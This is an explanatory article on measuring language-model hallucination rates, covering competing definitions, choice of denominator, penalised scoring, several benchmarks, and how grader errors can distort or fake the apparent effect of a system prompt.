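# Measuring hallucination rates in language models under different system prompts: metrics, confounds and paraphrase controls

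## What is being measured when a model is said to hallucinate under a given prompt?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was working from. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by a stated total, such as the number of questions in a test. Developers use this rate to compare models and to compare prompts, which are the instructions that accompany a question.

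In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

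### False statements and unsupported statements

Researchers can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination because they check it against different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

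Liu and colleagues trace the history of this disagreement. In machine translation, "hallucination" first meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the input document did not support, even if that part was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, people began to use the word for factual errors in general.

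Liu and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should state three choices: what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. By their definition, a response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is judged false; claims judged "unknown" do not count. This affects the total when a summary includes a detail that the source document neither confirms nor contradicts, because the older summarization standard counts that detail as a hallucination and a strict test for falsehood does not.

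Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, draw the line in another place. They separate hallucination from factuality, by which they mean correctness against established outside sources. For them a hallucination is output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the text it received with the question. Their examples show how far the two can come apart:

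- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, after the Paris games of 2024. The answer is out of date and therefore wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.
- A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels. This is an *extrinsic* hallucination: nothing in the training data supports it.
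- A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true and still an *intrinsic* hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

*HalluLens* treats hallucination and factual accuracy as separate problems with separate remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without having learned anything, while a model with access to better documents can get more facts right. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction and uses one test set for answers based on supplied documents and others for answers from memory.

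Few people can inspect a model's training data, which makes the distinction harder to apply. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. A test that only compares answers with a key measures falsehood, whatever the cause. It can't distinguish an invented answer from an outdated one, so it counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

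### Knowing little and inventing much

A model that lacks a fact can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Any other response is an attempted answer. In practice, the boundary is blurry. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, describes a spectrum that includes partial abstentions, where a model says it can't answer and then offers a guess anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells the language model that grades its answers not to count a response as an abstention if it answers the question as written without enough caveats or expressed doubt, but how much is enough is still a matter of judgement.

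When abstentions are counted separately, each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, and two models with similar numbers of correct answers can give very different numbers of wrong ones. The table shows two such pairs. The first comes from Bang and colleagues, who asked each model 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. The second comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Figures are shares of all questions.

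| Model | Test | Abstained | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wikipedia questions | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wikipedia questions | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 1% | 24% | 75% |

Per hundred questions, the Qwen model gave four more correct answers than the Llama model and about 65 more false ones. OpenAI's o4-mini gave two more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more false ones. A ranking based only on the share of correct answers would put o4-mini slightly higher.

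These models are older, but among newer ones the most accurate model is still not the one that hallucinates least. In 2026 *All evaluations*, a page of public leaderboards from Artificial Analysis, listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate on one test of factual recall, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that test, at 67%. After a later update, Fable 5.1 still had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

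Language models invent answers partly for statistical reasons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can reduce this rate, but the usual way of scoring tests favors guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess.

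A model may abstain even when it has information about the answer, so the abstention column is not a measure of ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test on questions where random guessing would score 50%. The researchers took the questions on which models had chosen an "Unknown" option, removed that option and asked again. The models then scored around 66% on average, so they had enough information to beat chance and had abstained because the prompt offered the option. When asked to explain these abstentions, the models answered that the question was unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. The Llama model in the table may well be able to answer more than the 9% of questions it got right.

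### Why one question can get two answers

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for the company's Claude models comes to about 3.5 English characters. To write an answer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

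$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the token after that. This is sampling, and a sampled answer is the product of one such series of draws.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks it.

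When a model has no firm answer, sampling can produce a different answer on each attempt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Most likely, many dates had similar probabilities, so each attempt sampled a different one, and abstaining was too improbable to appear in three attempts.

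Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the variation in practice, though in theory it should. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 runs of a single request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", on a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, and a server adds them in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in rounding can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Fixing the order of the additions made all 1,000 texts identical.

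Differently worded outputs can give the same answer. A grader, the person or program that labels answers as correct, false or abstaining, would presumably treat both versions of Feynman's birthplace alike, because Queens is in New York City. But changing one token in a birthday can make a true answer false. Two runs of the same test can therefore give somewhat different hallucination rates, even with the same model, questions and prompt.

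A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or tester places before the conversation, separate from the user's question. The University of Virginia's glossary for users of its computing service describes it as a hidden prompt that sets rules such as tone, role or safety limits for the whole conversation. The model processes the system prompt and the question together as tokens, and the probability of each token in the answer depends on all the tokens before it. A change to the system prompt can therefore change the answer to the same question, even if a human reader would consider the change to the prompt unimportant.

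### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an instruction to be cautious reduces hallucinations. The tester runs one model twice on the same 1,000 factual questions, with no documents supplied. In the first run the system prompt is neutral; this is the baseline prompt:

> You are a helpful assistant. Answer the user's question.

In the second run the tester uses the treatment prompt, the one whose effect is in question:

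> Answer only if you are certain. If you are not certain, say you do not know.

In a hypothetical test, a model gives 300 false answers in 1,000 responses under the baseline prompt and 180 in 1,000 under the treatment prompt. A company could truthfully advertise this as a 40% reduction in hallucinations. Liu and colleagues use a claim of this form, that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", to ask what such a number measures.

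There are 120 fewer false answers, but the two percentages don't show what replaced them. The model may have answered more questions correctly or abstained more often. It may also have abstained on questions it previously answered correctly, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure that loss to users. The size of the drop also depends on whether the tester divides by all 1,000 questions or only by the attempted answers, and on how the grader treats a reply such as "probably 1923".

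The tester meant to vary caution, but the two prompts also differ in other ways. The treatment prompt has 16 words to the baseline's 9, omits the role of helpful assistant, and supplies a ready-made way to abstain. The last difference may matter, because in the experiment with the "Unknown" option, merely offering that option led models to abstain on questions they could often answer. The same effect might explain some of the drop of 120 false answers, without the model having become better at judging what it knows.

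The instruction to stay silent when unsure may lower the hallucination rate because of its meaning or because of the particular tokens in the prompt, where "certain" and "not" each occur twice. If the meaning lowers the rate, a paraphrase should lower it by a similar amount. If the effect depends on those tokens, it may shrink or vanish when a paraphrase removes them. A tester can find out by running the 1,000 questions again under a paraphrase.

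## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

In the worked example, a cautious system prompt cut the number of false answers from 300 to 180 per 1,000 questions. Testers calculate a hallucination rate by dividing such a count by a denominator, but they don't all use the same one.

Every response in the test is correct, false or an abstention. Let $c$, $f$ and $a$ stand for the three counts. Three rates are common:

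$$\underbrace{\frac{f}{c+f+a}}_{\text{over all questions}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{f}{c+f}}_{\text{over attempted answers}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{f}{f+a}}_{\text{over questions not answered correctly}}$$

Here are two invented models that each take a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 300 |
| False | 370 | 200 |
| Abstained | 60 | 500 |
| False answers over all questions | 37.0% | 20.0% |
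| False answers over attempted answers | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| False answers over questions not answered correctly | 86.0% | 28.6% |

Model B has a lower first rate than Model A and a much lower third rate, but a slightly higher second rate. The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of questions the model attempts, which is 94% for Model A and 50% for Model B. Model B's lower first rate therefore comes entirely from answering less often, since it is wrong about as often as Model A when it does answer.

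The rate over all questions estimates how often a user who asks this mix of questions will get a false answer. It is the natural choice for someone deciding whether to deploy a model to customers, provided they also check how many correct answers the customers would lose. The rate over attempted answers indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. A model can score very well on this second rate by answering ten easy questions and declining the other 990.

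The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right one. It can look odd for very accurate models. A model with 999 correct answers, one false answer and no abstentions scores 100%, the worst possible result.

This third rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model B now correctly answers 200 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It still gives 200 false answers, so its rate over all questions stays at 20.0%. Its rate over attempted answers falls from 40.0% to 28.6%, and its rate over questions not answered correctly rises from 28.6% to 40.0%.

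The third rate, however, doesn't depend on how many easy questions a test contains. If the tester deletes 200 questions that Model A answered correctly, its rate over all questions rises from 37.0% to 46.3% and its rate over attempted answers from 39.4% to 50.0%. The third rate stays at 86.0% because it excludes correct answers.

### One prompt effect in three sizes

The same choice affects comparisons between prompts. In the worked example, the baseline prompt might give 600 correct answers, 300 false answers and 100 abstentions, while the cautious treatment prompt might give 420 correct answers, 180 false answers and 400 abstentions.

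| False answers divided by | Baseline prompt | Treatment prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30.0% | 18.0% | 40% |
| Attempted answers | 33.3% | 30.0% | 10% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75.0% | 31.0% | 59% |

All three reductions are correct. The middle row shows the smallest one and is probably the most informative about how well the model judges when to abstain. Under the treatment prompt, the model attempts 600 questions instead of 900. If it had replaced a random third of its answers with "I don't know", it would have been left with 400 correct answers and 200 false ones. It actually has 420 and 180, so it chose when to abstain only a little better than chance.

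Random abstention leaves the rate over attempted answers unchanged on average and lowers the other two. The rate over attempted answers is therefore the one to use when testing whether a prompt makes a model more selective. But its denominator changes with the prompt, so the rates for two prompts cover different sets of questions. Only the rate over all questions has the same denominator for both prompts. Publishing the three counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

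### Putting a price on a false answer

A hallucination rate alone doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that never answers gets 0% over all questions. One remedy is a total score in which each correct answer earns one point, each abstention earns zero, and each false answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester picks in advance.

The penalty has this form so that $t$ works as a confidence threshold. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

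$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. This is greater than zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.5$ a false answer costs one point, with $t = 0.75$ it costs three, and with $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. With $t = 0$ it costs nothing, and the score becomes the ordinary count of correct answers that Kalai and colleagues criticize for rewarding guesses.

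At $t = 0.5$, Model A scores $570 - 370 = 200$ and Model B scores $300 - 200 = 100$. At $t = 0.75$, Model A falls to −540 and Model B to −300. They score the same when $t$ is about 0.61. Someone brainstorming quiz answers might reasonably prefer A. Someone checking drug doses should prefer B, or neither, because at $t = 0.75$ both score worse than a model that abstains on every question.

These comparisons hold the answers fixed. If the instructions announced the penalty, either model might abstain more and score better, so a test that uses a high $t$ without announcing it partly measures how readily the model abstains by default. Different mixes of correct answers, false answers and abstentions can also produce the same score. At $t = 0.5$, a model can score 200 points with 200 correct answers and 800 abstentions, or with 600 correct answers and 400 false ones.

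### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports both a penalised score and a hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure whether a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when it can't. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from taxation to Python libraries. In the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) scores a correct answer +1, a false one −1 and an abstention 0, which is the penalised score with $t = 0.5$.

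The grader, a language model, sorts responses into four classes: correct, incorrect, partial answer and not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the third of the three rates, with partial answers added to the denominator. A model that gives a partial answer instead of a wrong one lowers its hallucination rate, just as it would by abstaining. The company describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined. This description assumes that the model should have declined every question it failed to answer correctly. That is a strong assumption, because some wrong answers are slips on questions the model could have got right.

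Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

On the version 1.1 leaderboard the top three differ according to the measure:

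| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (−100 to 100) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The labels "max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

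These figures give the approximate shares of correct and false answers, assuming that partial answers score zero. Fable 5.1 at its highest setting has 68% correct and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers are false. Its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or roughly 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% correct and 5% false. So Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per hundred questions and about 17 more false ones. Carbon leads because the test subtracts a full point for a false answer, and Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below about half a point.

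Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not in the top three by net score. With a rate of 4%, it could miss the top three only if it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The very small model that led an earlier version of the board with a rate of 1% presumably achieved its low rate in the same way, by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Raising accuracy by one percentage point therefore improves a model's index score twice as much as lowering its hallucination rate by one point.

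### Counting claims instead of answers

When a model writes several paragraphs rather than one short answer, some statements may be true and others false, so researchers often split the response into separate claims and check each one. The rate is then the number of claims that fail the check divided by the number checked.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

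Except in programming, a grading program extracts claims that come with a citation, searches the web and opens the full text of the sources, including PDFs. It then makes two checks:

- Does the cited source exist, with the details the model gave?
- Does the source support the claim?

A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. In an example from the paper, a model cites SimpleQA and states that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

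The next table gives results for two models with and without web search. The overall rate averages the four subjects, and the last two columns cover only the research questions.

| Model | Overall rate | Source check failed | Support check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
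| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the table is out of date as a ranking, but it still shows how much the two kinds of failure can differ. With web search, both models mostly cited real sources, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims went beyond what the source contained. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to research papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Some of the failed claims may be true, because the test measures whether the citation supports the claim, which is what a lawyer or doctor relying on the citation needs to know.

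A claim-level rate doesn't account for how much a model writes. A response with six false claims out of 30 has a rate of 20%, lower than the 33% for a response with one false claim out of three. Fan and colleagues check at most five randomly chosen claims per response, so that a long response doesn't outweigh a short one. A refusal contains no claims, so it doesn't affect the rate.

Claims within a conversation also depend on each other. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, so a single invented source can produce several failures. Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

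Programming also has a different denominator. Citations are rare in programming responses, so the grader reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, import or function call. Rates calculated this way are higher than claim-level rates. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a response with ten claims has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of containing at least one false claim. HalluHard's overall rate averages three claim-level rates with one response-level rate, so it isn't strictly a share of either claims or responses.

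### Questions about things that do not exist

Checking claims against sources is slow and expensive. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoid it by asking models about things that don't exist, so any information a model supplies about them must be false. They made more than 60,000 names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and removed every name that appeared in it.

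The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions on which the model doesn't abstain, counting a reply that the thing doesn't exist as an abstention. No response can be a correct answer in the ordinary sense, so $c$ is zero. The rate over all questions therefore equals the rate over questions not answered correctly, and the rate over attempted answers is always 100%.

Jung and Gonen asked about each name in several ways. Across six small open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. Asking what a term means assumes that it has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did. Testing only existence questions would underestimate how often the models invent things in ordinary use, where people rarely begin by asking whether a term is real.

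The averages combine very different rates. Gemma 3 hallucinated on 73.3% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate in this test may reflect a general reluctance to answer. A tester needs a matching set of real names to tell whether a model knows which names are real or is just reluctant to answer.

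Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones, but a smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests otherwise. It used 350 short questions, some of which had the same wording for fabricated artworks and papers as for obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the fabricated items and struggled with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, whereas a fabricated item leaves none. The two studies used different models and made up their items differently, so both could be right about what they tested. Still, it is risky to assume that a model that recognises a fake conference will also abstain on a real one that rarely appears in its training data. PhantomBench is best suited to testing whether a model accepts a false premise.

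### Equal knowledge, different rates

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system that distinguishes between models that have equal knowledge but make up different amounts. Their questions come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a person and a place of birth. In one question, the model must give a short overview of the actor Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children.

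The grader first checks whether the response matches a description of the right person or thing. A response that doesn't match gets no points and counts towards a *breadth* hallucination rate. Otherwise, the grader checks the three requested facts and gives a point for each correct one. Errors at this stage count towards a separate *depth* rate. A model that abstains gets one point.

Suppose two models can write accurate biographies of the same 60 of 100 subjects but have no information about the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores $180 + 40 = 220$ points. The second invents 40 biographies and scores 180. Their hallucination rates over all questions are 0% and 40%, even though they have the same information.

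The point for abstaining works much like a penalty for false answers. A model with probability $p$ of getting each fact right expects $3p$ points from answering, if it at least identifies the subject, so answering pays when $p$ is above one third. This is a more lenient threshold than the one half in AA-Omniscience. (Robertson and colleagues also weight accuracy by the difficulty of the questions, since each run draws new ones at random.)

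Splitting the rate into breadth and depth helps locate a problem. A high breadth rate suggests that the model doesn't recognise some subjects, and a high depth rate suggests that it knows some only superficially. One weakness is that the grader marks omitted facts as incorrect. If a biography never mentions the person's children, the omission can apparently count as a hallucination, even though the biography says nothing false about them.

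Real models rarely know exactly the same things, but gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, compared earlier, gave nearly the same number of correct answers on SimpleQA. False answers made up 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's attempted answers and 76% of o4-mini's. As a share of the questions each model did not answer correctly, they made up 33% and 99%. The model that abstained more, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was also right more often when it answered, so its abstentions fell disproportionately on questions it would have got wrong.

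### Why rates from different tests don't compare

The choice of questions alone can change a hallucination rate from nearly zero to more than half. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own test, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8%.

Tests also score the same response differently. If a model replies that it doesn't know, AA-Omniscience includes the reply in the denominator, and HalluHard has no claim to check. PhantomBench counts the reply as a success, and KGHaluBench gives it one point out of three. A system prompt that encourages abstention would therefore change the four tests' results by different amounts, and it might affect HalluHard's results only through the claims the model still makes.

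Similar hallucination rates can come from different tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model a rate of 4.2% on an internal test, close to Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed Astra's rate to 2% within hours and later changed it back. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol hallucinates about three times as often as Astra by the original figures and nearly five times as often by the revised ones.

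OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra gives hardly any detail about the test and omits the number of items. If the test had 500 items and the rate covers all of them, the change from 4.2% to 2% represents 11 answers. With 5,000 items, it would represent 110, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

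## Who decides that an answer is false, and can the prompt bias the decision?

A hallucination rate depends on a grader's decisions about which answers are false. Tests involve thousands of answers, so people usually check a small sample and software grades the rest. Grading errors distort the rate. They can also bias a comparison between two system prompts, because a system prompt changes how a model phrases its answers, and a grader may judge one style more accurately than another.

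### Matching strings

The cheapest grader is a program that compares the answer with a reference answer. It typically converts both to lower case and strips the punctuation. Then it either requires an exact match or searches for the reference inside the answer. If the reference is "Queens, New York", exact match accepts "queens new york" and rejects "He was born in Queens". Searching inside the answer is less strict, but it would also accept "He was not born in Queens, New York".

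Exact match can reject many correct answers. For *TPBench* (2026), a test of methods for shortening dialogues, people judged whether 600 model answers meant the same as their references. They found that about 39% did, but exact match rejected all 600.

### Asking a model to compare

Many tests now use a language model as the grader because it can recognise a paraphrase. The grader receives the question, the reference, the answer and a set of labels with rules for applying them. The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has separate labels for refusals, correct answers and incorrect answers. Under its rules, an answer of the form "X or Y" is incorrect unless both candidates are right. The researchers had a person label 50 answers per model for each type of question, and the grader's labels matched that person's on at least 98% of them.

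Graders and people often agree closely on short factual answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the grader's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and the two people, and 0.95 between the two people.

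Agreement was lower in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which reports that GPT-4o matched human labels on 82.6% to 93% of answers across three question sets. People also find some answers hard to grade. In *Place Matters* (2025), a study of legal questions, kappa between human annotators was only 0.66. A grader that agrees closely with one of those annotators may just share that person's reading of the law.

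The wording of the grader's instructions also affects its decisions. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave models a sentence and two paraphrases, one of which contained a hallucination. Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 out of 1 when they asked which paraphrase was a hallucination, and 0.87 when they asked which one supported the original sentence. Editing the grading prompt halfway through a study may therefore change the results more than the treatment does.

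### Votes and claim checks

Some testers take the majority label from several models, as the Phare benchmark does with three. If three graders each mislabel 10% of answers and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if they all mislabel the same answers, for example by mistaking cautious answers for abstentions, the majority is wrong on 10%, no better than a single grader. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to check labels from people and models, cites evidence that model graders' errors are substantially correlated. Graders from the same model family, or with the same instructions, are especially likely to make the same errors.

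For long answers, a grader can check each claim separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such pipeline, in which the model o3 lists the factual claims in an answer that bear on the question. Another instance of o3 receives these claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, then searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. HalluHard checks claims in a similar way.

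This gives the grader more ways to fail, since it can overlook a claim or rely on a bad source. OpenAI tested a related grader, also with web access, by having people assess the claims it had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

Human labels are not always reliable. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries where models had disagreed with the existing human labels. They chose "hallucination" for 83% of the 41 summaries from one test set and 73% of the 100 from another. Either the original annotators had missed many hallucinations or the new pair applied a stricter standard.

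### How a grader's mistakes become a prompt effect

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real hallucinations that it labels as hallucinations. Its *specificity* is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The rate it reports is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

where the first term covers the hallucinations it catches and the second covers its false alarms.

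A grader can agree with people on most answers and still give a very different rate of incorrect answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test using legal questions, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but it marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, while people marked 28.0%. Its sensitivity to incorrect answers was about 0.97, but its specificity was only 0.85, partly because it rejected answers that were vague but consistent with the facts.

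If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same under both prompts, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the worked example, the true rates were 30% and 18%. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would report 35.5% and 25.3%, shrinking the drop from 12 points to 10.2. The relative reduction falls further, from 40% to 29%, because false alarms inflate both rates.

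Unequal error is more dangerous. Suppose the true rate is 20% under both prompts, so the treatment prompt has no effect. Sensitivity is 0.95 throughout, but specificity is 0.98 for answers given under the baseline prompt and 0.90 for those given under the treatment prompt. Per 1,000 answers, the grader reports:

| | Baseline prompt | Treatment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught, out of 200 | 190 | 190 |
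| False alarms, out of 800 other answers | 16 | 80 |
| Observed rate | 20.6% | 27.0% |

The treatment prompt appears to raise the hallucination rate by 6.4 points. With 1,000 answers per prompt, a standard significance test would give p < 0.001 for this gap. Adding questions would make the false result look even more certain.

A small change in the grader's accuracy can even reverse a result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a product change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The grader rejects 95% of bad answers both before and after the change, but the share of good answers it recognises drops from 90% to 87%. As a result, the measured share of good answers falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

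*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) looked for grading errors that vary with the prompt in real data. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic grader used rules for clear cases and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. In a sample of 288 answers, the grader agreed with a separate rater on 92.4%, which most papers would report as validation. Yet its false-alarm rate was 2.6% (1 of 38 answers) under one prompt and 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out equal rates.

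A larger check compared prompts on the same 300 pairs of model and question. The automatic grader counted 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up message that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. The separate rater put the difference at 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +7.8, so there may have been no effect. A stronger message also insisted that the invented thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. Its effect fell from 11.3 points with the grader to 7.0 with the rater but stayed above zero.

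Both the separate rater and the second rater Crayton used to check it were language models. The study therefore shows that two grading methods can disagree about a prompt effect, but it can't establish which is right. It also varied follow-up messages rather than system prompts, though the arithmetic is the same for both.

### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can turn the formula around:

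$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example above, it gives 20% for both the baseline prompt (0.186/0.93) and the treatment prompt (0.17/0.85).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what the correction needs. People must label a calibration sample that contains both hallucinations and other answers, so that the tester can estimate sensitivity and specificity. The two must add up to more than 1, meaning that the grader does better than random labelling. And the grader must make its mistakes at the same rates in the calibration sample as in the full test. (Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" and "specificity"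 are the other way round.)

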